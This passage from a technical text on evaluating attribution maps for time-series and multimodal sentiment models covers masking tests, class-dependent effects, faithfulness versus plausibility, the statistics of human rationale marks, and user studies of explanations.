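| MIMIC-III | 0.549 | 0.597 | 0.243 | 0.250 |
| PAM (body movement) | 0.573 | 0.602 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Boiler | 0.752 | 1.578 | 0.759 | 1.259 |
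| Epilepsy | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.057 |
| Wafer | 0.500 | 0.674 | 0.500 | 0.674 |
| Freezer | 0.405 | 0.409 | 0.405 | 0.409 |

TIMING scores higher in every row, but its advantage varies widely. It doubles the score for Boiler, while for Freezer the difference of 0.004 is far smaller than the standard error of about 0.11. Filling in zeros suits both methods because their scores also use a baseline of zero. When the researchers filled in averages for MIMIC-III instead, TIMING's lead shrank from 8.7% to 2.9%, and it only tied with Gradient SHAP.

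Ordinary integrated gradients did surprisingly well on MIMIC-III, beating several newer methods designed for time series, including ones that had scored best under the older measures. This is good evidence that the choice of measure affected earlier rankings. The comparison includes thirteen other methods but no random ranking, so it is harder to judge how good any score is in absolute terms.

A method can score high on this measure without finding the cells a researcher planted. On the synthetic Switch-Feature dataset, TIMING had the highest cumulative difference, 0.208, compared with 0.158 for ContraLSP, a method that learns masks. But TIMING recovered far fewer of the informative cells, scoring 0.434 on recall against ContraLSP's 0.851. Jang and colleagues care more about the cumulative difference, because a network may not use all the planted cells.

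### Masking tests that work for only one class

Suppose a model rates a fully masked clip −1. Masking can then move a clip rated +2 by three points, but may not move a clip rated −1 at all, however good the map is. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found this kind of imbalance in classifiers. They tested five attribution methods on two kinds of convolutional network and four standard datasets, with six ways of filling masked cells and a range of constant values.

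Their degradation score compares masking the lowest-scoring time steps first with masking the highest-scoring ones first. It is the predicted class's probability under the first order minus its probability under the second, averaged as up to half the series is masked. A score of 1 is ideal, 0 means the order made no difference, and a negative score means the ranking was backwards.

The adjusted score is the mean score minus a penalty, which for two classes is half the difference between the class averages. If both classes have the same number of examples, the adjusted score equals the lower class average. For example, class averages of 1 and 0 give a mean of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0.

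These are the results for FordA, a set of machine recordings with two classes, with zeros as the filling and a network called InceptionTime:

| Method | Mean score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (masking parts of the input) | 0.205 | −0.001 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.173 | 0.000 |
| Plain gradient | −0.096 | −0.197 |

The mean for integrated gradients comes almost entirely from one class, which averages about 0.35, while the other class is at 0. The plain gradient's negative score also comes from one class. Baer and colleagues suggest that the networks associate certain filling values with one of the classes. For FordA and the similar dataset FordB, filling with 0.5 often gave better adjusted scores than filling with 0. The effect was weaker for ElectricDevices, which has seven classes. There the integrated gradients score fell from 0.187 to 0.118, but averaging over many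 pairs of classes may hide some of the imbalance.

A difference between classes could also mean that the maps really are better for one of them. To test this, Baer and colleagues built eight synthetic datasets in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025). Each series had 150 time steps of noise with one added feature: a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a trend. Compared with class 0, the feature in class 1 was twice as strong in half the datasets and twice as long in the other half. They could then compare the masking score with a direct measure of whether the maps highlighted the feature.

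The two measures often contradicted each other. The maps located the feature better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but the masking score was better for class 0 in six of them. For individual series, the correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

For waves of different strength, with masked values replaced by zeros, integrated gradients got a masking score of 0.778 for the weak wave and about 0 for the strong one. Yet they located the strong wave somewhat better, scoring 0.262 against 0.170 for the weak one. This result is striking because the network classified 99.7% of the examples correctly.

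This makes a good masking score weak evidence that a map has found the feature that distinguishes the classes. It doesn't prove that the score is wrong, because a network can recognise a level shift from its edges alone, so a faithful map might leave out most of the shift. For sentiment, it would make sense to report results separately for positive, negative and neutral clips, and to repeat the test with at least one other filling.

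### What each test can rule out

Agreement between tests is more convincing when they have different weaknesses. For example, deletion and cumulative prediction difference can both go wrong because of the same filling value, while a factor swap doesn't use one.

| Test | A bad result suggests | A good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Small move of f | An error in the code | Whether the profile holds for differences between real clips |
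| Large move or swap of f | The profile holds only very close to the current f | What the encoder used to compute f |
| Random weights | The map doesn't depend on that part of the model | Whether the map is correct |
| Shuffled labels | Peaks that don't depend on the ratings | Whether the peaks reflect sentiment or something that accompanies it, such as laughter |
| Deletion or insertion | A poor ranking, cancelling effects or an unsuitable filling | How the prediction responds to small changes |
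| Cumulative prediction difference | A ranking that misses influential cells | Whether the response is due to missing information or to strange inputs |
| Retraining | Highlighted moments that add little to the rest of the clip | Whether the original model used those moments |
| Comparison with a planted feature | A poor map, or a network that uses only part of the feature | Whether the method works as well on real clips |

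## What does agreement with human judgement show?

A map that highlights the moments people find expressive is plausible, but it may still be unfaithful. A person watching a clip can judge where the speaker expresses an opinion, but can't tell which parts of the clip a model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that people who understood a model well enough to judge its explanations wouldn't need them.

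They consider an explanation especially dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation sounds sensible but doesn't reflect how the model arrived at the prediction, the judge may rely on a prediction she would otherwise have questioned.

### Four maps of one clip

Take the reviewer who says "this movie was different" and frowns, and suppose most of the negative reviews in the training data happened to be recorded on a microphone with a hum. One model has learned to use the word "different" and the frown, another has learned to use the hum, and both rate the clip −1.4.

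| What the model used | What the map highlights | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "different" and the frown | "different" and the frown | Yes | Yes |
| The hum | Background noise, equally at all four words | Yes | No |
| The hum | "different" and the frown | No | Yes |
| "different" and the frown | "this" | No | No |

Human raters would approve of any map that highlights "different" and the frown, whichever model it came from, so their approval can't show whether the model used the frown or the hum.

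A gradient profile describes only the decoder, so it can produce the plausible but unfaithful map even when the software has no errors. The hum went with negative reviews in the training data, so even an f computed from the hum helps the decoder generate a frown, and the face profile can peak at "different". Rerunning the model would reveal the problem, because filtering out the hum would change the rating and removing the frown would not.

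The map that highlights the background noise would match human marks poorly, although it is the one a developer most needs to see. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against testing faithfulness with correct answers from people. Those answers reflect what a model should do, but an explanation also has to account for the model's mistakes.

Real maps are rarely as clear-cut as these four. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to be unfaithful for some inputs, and recommend measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions.

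### The check in the 2018 paper

Tsai and colleagues compared the peaks in their one published plot with what the speaker said and how they said it. The main text presents the match as an observation and doesn't mention anyone marking expressive moments before seeing the plot. A person who already knows where the peaks are will probably find something expressive near them. The descriptions, which included positive words, a hesitant tone and an emphatic tone, were also broad enough that much of a lively review could fit at least one of them.

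Suppose a third of the words in a video fit one of the descriptions, and the plot has four peaks at random positions. The chance that all four peaks fall on fitting words is about 1%, but the chance that at least one does is about 80%, so a few matching examples are weak evidence.

The plot supports the modest claim that the generated words and voice respond to f more strongly at some moments than at others, and that a person would call some of those moments expressive. This is a reasonable result for a first demonstration and makes the profile worth testing further. But the plot would look the same if the encoder had computed the same f from a hum.

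If raters had marked the video without seeing the profile, the researchers could have measured plausibility by counting hits and misses and comparing them with chance, instead of relying on an impression. To learn anything about faithfulness, they would still have had to change the recording and rerun the model.

### How to collect human marks

In a sound procedure, researchers choose clips at random and have raters who never see a map mark the words at which the speaker expresses an opinion. Before computing any profile, the researchers write down how many top-scoring words they will compare with the marks and what will count as a match.

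Raters need to mark words, voice and face separately, because each has its own profile. One group can read the transcript, another watch the video without sound, and a third listen to the voice. The voice is the hardest to isolate, since a listener who hears "wonderful" may mark the voice there even if the tone is flat. Filtering out the high frequencies makes the words hard to understand but keeps most of the pitch and rhythm.

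The next step is to measure how well the raters agree with each other. Suppose two raters each mark 4 of 20 words and have 3 of them in common. They agree on 18 words, the 3 that both marked and the 15 that neither did, which is 90%. That sounds impressive, but two people marking 4 words at random would agree on 68% on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

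A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the raters had only 2 words in common, kappa would be 0.38. A map with 2 of its top 4 words among one rater's marks would then match that rater as well as the other rater does, and it would be unfair to expect a closer match.

When raters disagree, a majority vote discards information. *Disagreeing Rationales*, a 2026 paper on hate speech detection, describes a measure that keeps it. If three of five raters mark a word, the word gets a relevance of 0.6, and the measure compares these values with the model's attention weights. The measure therefore penalizes an attention map less for missing a word that divided the raters than for missing one they all marked.

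The researchers also have to choose a tolerance in time. Counting a peak one word away from a mark as a hit is reasonable, because expressions don't start and stop exactly with a word. But if the 4 marked words are well apart, a tolerance of one word on either side means that 12 of the 20 words count as hits. Four random peaks would then score 2.4 hits on average instead of 0.8. Someone who chooses the tolerance after seeing the map can easily make a poor result look good.

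It also matters what raters are asked. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which people gave convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes experimenters had secretly manipulated. Raters may therefore be wrong about which moment shaped their opinion of a clip. Asking them where the speaker expresses an opinion avoids some of this problem. Researchers could also blank out one moment, show the clip to new raters and see whether the overall rating changes.

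Researchers have studied such marks in emotional speech for a decade. *SEER* (2025), a benchmark for finding the passages that give evidence of an emotion, cites papers from 2016 and 2018 by Parthasarathy and Busso on using agreement to define and predict emotionally salient regions.

### How much overlap does chance produce?

Suppose raters mark 4 of a clip's 20 words, and the map's top 4 words include 2 of them. Half the marks sounds like a good result. If the map had chosen its 4 words at random, each would have had a 4 in 20 chance of being a marked one, which gives 0.8 matches on average. There are 4,845 ways to choose 4 words out of 20, and counting them gives the probability of each result:

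| Marked words in the top 4 | Ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,820 | 37.6% |
| 1 | 2,240 | 46.2% |
| 2 | 720 | 14.9% |
| 3 | 64 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.02% |

A random map would match 2 or more words in about 16% of clips, so a single clip with 2 matches is weak evidence. Ten such clips would be much stronger, because their 20 matches would be about five standard deviations above the 8 expected by chance.

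This calculation treats the words as independent, but most maps are smooth. A decoder's memory spreads a peak over several words, so the top-scoring words tend to be neighbours. Human marks cluster too, as they would in the phrase "very profound and deep".

Suppose the raters mark 4 neighbouring words and the map's top 4 are also neighbours. In the table, the probability of a complete match is 1 in 4,845. But a run of 4 words has only 20 possible positions in the clip, if we let it wrap around from the end to the beginning, so the probability of a complete match is 1 in 20. The probability of matching at least 2 words is 25% instead of 16%. The average overlap is still 0.8 words, but large overlaps are much more common.

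The remedy is to shift every score in the map one word later, move the last score to the beginning, and count the matches again. For a 20-word clip, repeating this for all 19 possible shifts shows how often a map with the same shape would match the marks by luck. A single clip of this length can never give a probability below 1 in 20, so the test needs several clips. With several, one shifts each map by a random amount, adds up the matches, and repeats this a few thousand times.

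Shifting doesn't protect against a positional bias. If the profile rises towards the end of every clip, and reviewers tend to save their verdict for the end, the unshifted maps will match the marks better than the shifted ones, even if the maps contain nothing specific to the clip. To check for this, one can test whether each clip's marks match its own profile better than the profile of a different clip of similar length.

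### Do human marks and causal tests rank methods alike?

Explanations that people find plausible are often not faithful to the model's reasoning, according to recent work on answering questions about videos and documents. There is less evidence for emotion recognition. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as well studied outside affective computing, the field concerned with recognising emotion. In speech emotion recognition, *Beyond saliency* (2025) finds the time regions that a saliency map highlights most and checks them against acoustic cues that experts associate with each emotion. This can show what a highlighted region sounds like, which a heat map alone doesn't. But the cues come from theories of how people express emotion, so a match is still only evidence of plausibility.

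The most detailed comparison is in *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Its method explains answers from models that take in text, images, audio and video. It needs no gradients and instead uses attention, the weights a model gives to earlier positions as it writes each word. The method divides a recording into units of about one second. For each sentence in the answer, it averages attention over the last third of the model's layers and adds up the attention on each unit.

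Adding up the weights matters because a second of video occupies hundreds of positions. If 200 positions each have a weight of 0.002, the second has a total weight of 0.4, but a single word with a weight of 0.1 has a higher peak. In a preliminary study with 1,000 questions, rankings based on peaks agreed with human marks no better than chance, while rankings based on totals did better.

Yan and colleagues then compared several methods in two ways. The human measure is the probability that a unit marked by people ranks above an unmarked one, so chance is 0.5. The causal measure is how much less likely the model's answer becomes when they hide the top-ranked units, beyond the effect of hiding the same number of random units. They hid a fifth of each video by replacing it with black frames, and 2 of the 15 passages and images from each document. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with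 246 video questions and 400 document questions:

| Method | Video: human measure | Video: causal measure | Documents: human measure | Documents: causal measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.604 | 0.008 | 0.763 | 0.216 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.549 | 0.016 | 0.721 | 0.368 |
| ContextCite | 0.566 | 0.016 | 0.743 | 0.389 |
| OmniTrace | 0.637 | 0.016 | 0.829 | 0.351 |

Leave-one-out hides each unit in turn and records the effect on the answer. ContextCite hides random groups of units and fits a linear model to the effects. Embedding similarity uses separate networks to measure how closely each unit resembles a sentence of the answer, and doesn't require access to the internals of the model that generated the answer.

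Embedding similarity agreed with people better than leave-one-out and ContextCite did, for both videos and documents, but its causal effect was only about half as large as theirs. A researcher who chose a method by its agreement with people would therefore prefer embedding similarity, which ignores the model's computation, to two methods that measure the model's response directly. The causal test favours those two because they hide units in the same way as the test, but this doesn't explain why they agree less with people.

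The ranking of methods also depends on how agreement with humans is measured. OmniTrace was better at finding the right part of a video than the right second. It had the best overall agreement on videos, but its highest-ranked second fell within the human-marked span only 23.0% of the time, compared with 21.5% by chance. ContextCite's highest-ranked second fell within the span 34.2% of the time.

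Yan and colleagues also hid the passages and images that people had marked. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, this had an effect of 0.211, compared with 0.348 for hiding OmniTrace's selection. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, the effect was 0.334 for the human marks and only 0.105 for OmniTrace's selection. These comparisons are approximate because the human sets varied in size. The marks were the same for both models, so they don't show how much either model relied on the marked material. But hiding that material had more effect than hiding random material in all three models tested, so the marks had some relevance.

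Yan and colleagues' audio dataset had no human marks, so the comparison doesn't cover sound. They did test a model's own citations for audio, by prompting Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to cite a time span after each sentence. Of the 120 audio answers that contained a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions. When the model cited valid audio evidence, hiding it had less than a third of the effect of hiding the same amount of audio selected by OmniTrace. Readers could easily find such citations convincing because they look precise.

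In *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) studied a video agent, a system that retrieves frames from a long video before it answers a question. They scrambled the retrieved frames so that shapes were unrecognisable, then reran the last part of the process. The answer changed in 63.9% of reruns, compared with 34.6% when they left the frames intact. The difference of 29.3 percentage points shows that the agent often depended on the frames.

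For individual questions, however, this difference was only weakly associated with how well the retrieved frames covered the time spans people had annotated. This may be partly due to noise. With three reruns per condition, the score for a question with average rates has a standard error of about 39 percentage points, which is larger than the average effect. A score this noisy couldn't correlate strongly with anything, so the weak association is weaker evidence against the human annotations than it first appears.

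Text classifiers show a similar pattern. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) found no consistent relationship between agreement with human marks and how well a circuit, a small part of the network, preserved the model's behaviour. RoBERTa models had some of the best agreement with people but often weak circuits, while several BERT models had the opposite combination.

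Causal measures can also contradict each other, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses. Suppose a model's rating is min(1, w + v) + 0.4b, where w is a positive word, v a cheerful voice and b a smile, all equal to 1. The rating is 1.4. Removing the word changes nothing, because the voice alone keeps the first term at 1, while removing the smile lowers the rating by 0.4. The removal test therefore ranks the smile above the word. But keeping only the word gives a rating of 1, and keeping only the smile gives 0.4, so a test that keeps one input ranks the word higher. If human raters choose the word, they agree with the second test but not the first. Anyone reporting that human and causal rankings differ should therefore say which causal measure they used.

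### What people can do with an explanation

Instead of asking whether people like an explanation, one can ask whether it helps them with a task. Liang and colleagues did this for MultiViz, their set of tools for explaining multimodal models. In one experiment, 15 people tried to predict a model's output from its explanations. All of them had or were working towards a graduate degree in a technical subject and knew about machine-learning models. They worked in five groups of three, and each group saw more of the explanation than the one before. These are the results for CMU-MOSEI, a large sentiment corpus with words, voice and face:

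| What the group saw | Correct predictions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Important parts of each modality | 71.7% | 0.39 |
| Also interactions between modalities | 76.7% | 0.45 |
| Also the parts that activate the model's main internal features | 78.3% | 0.42 |
| Also other clips that activate the same features | 100% | 1.00 |
| Also the weight of each feature | 100% | 1.00 |

The agreement column uses Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The biggest improvement came from letting people see other clips, not from highlighting the clip in more detail. With three people per group and 20 examples each, the differences between the first three rows could easily be due to chance. In the first group, the standard deviation between people was 17.6 percentage points.

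No group made predictions without an explanation, so we can't tell how much even the simplest one helped. People can often guess a model's output by judging the clip themselves. If a model is correct on 80% of clips, a person who ignores the explanation and judges every clip correctly will predict the model's output 80% of the time. A fairer test would include a group without explanations and report results separately for the clips that the model gets wrong. Liang and colleagues say that people could predict the output whether or not it was correct. But they also cite a 2018 study by Chandrasekaran and others, in which existing explanations didn't help people predict a model's answers to questions about images.

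In a second experiment, 15 people in three groups described what individual features of such a question-answering model represented. When they saw only which parts of one example activated a feature, their agreement was 0.18. When they also saw other examples with the same feature, it rose to 0.60, and highlighting the relevant parts of those examples raised it to 0.69. Average confidence rose from 1.74 to 4.50 out of 5. Nobody knew the correct descriptions, so Liang and colleagues used agreement and confidence as substitutes for accuracy. But people can agree confidently on a wrong description, especially if they all see the same misleading picture.

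A third experiment did include a group without explanations. Ten people sorted a model's errors into failures to recognise something in one modality, failures to connect the modalities, and failures in the final prediction. On a dataset of questions about photographs, agreement was 0.14 without explanations and 0.60 with them. On a dataset of artificial scenes, it rose from 0.05 to 0.67. This is good evidence that the explanations increased agreement, though again not that people's conclusions were correct.

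Explanations that help people perform better at a task aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

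### The case for human checks

A faithful explanation can still be useless. The complete list of derivatives for the words in a 12-word clip has 3,600 entries, and it may describe the model's local behaviour perfectly and pass a causal test without helping a reader understand it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* accepts that explanations also have a social and communicative role, and that their value depends on the task. A plausible map may be enough for a viewer who wants to find the emotional passages in a long video.

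People can also help choose the units of an explanation, as cardiologists did by marking the waves in the heartbeat data that Menadjiev and colleagues use. People could mark the gestures in a film review for the same purpose, without assuming in advance which of them the model used.

Human judgement can also help to find bugs. In a study by Liang and colleagues, three people examined the features most active when a model wrongly answered questions about photographs, and found that two of the top five concerned colour. The model was right only 5.5% of the time when either its answer or the correct one was blue. The human observations led the researchers to search the code, where they found a bug in a widely used software package that swapped the red and blue channels of each image.

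A study can also make human success depend on faithfulness. Researchers could train one model on clean recordings and another on recordings in which every negative review has an added hum, then remove the hum to confirm that only the second model relies on it. They could then show people maps from both models for the same clip and ask which model relies on the hum. With 20 pairs, people who guess would get 10 right on average, and would get 15 or more right by chance about 2% of the time. If a method highlighted emotional words for both models, people would have to guess, even if the maps looked convincing.
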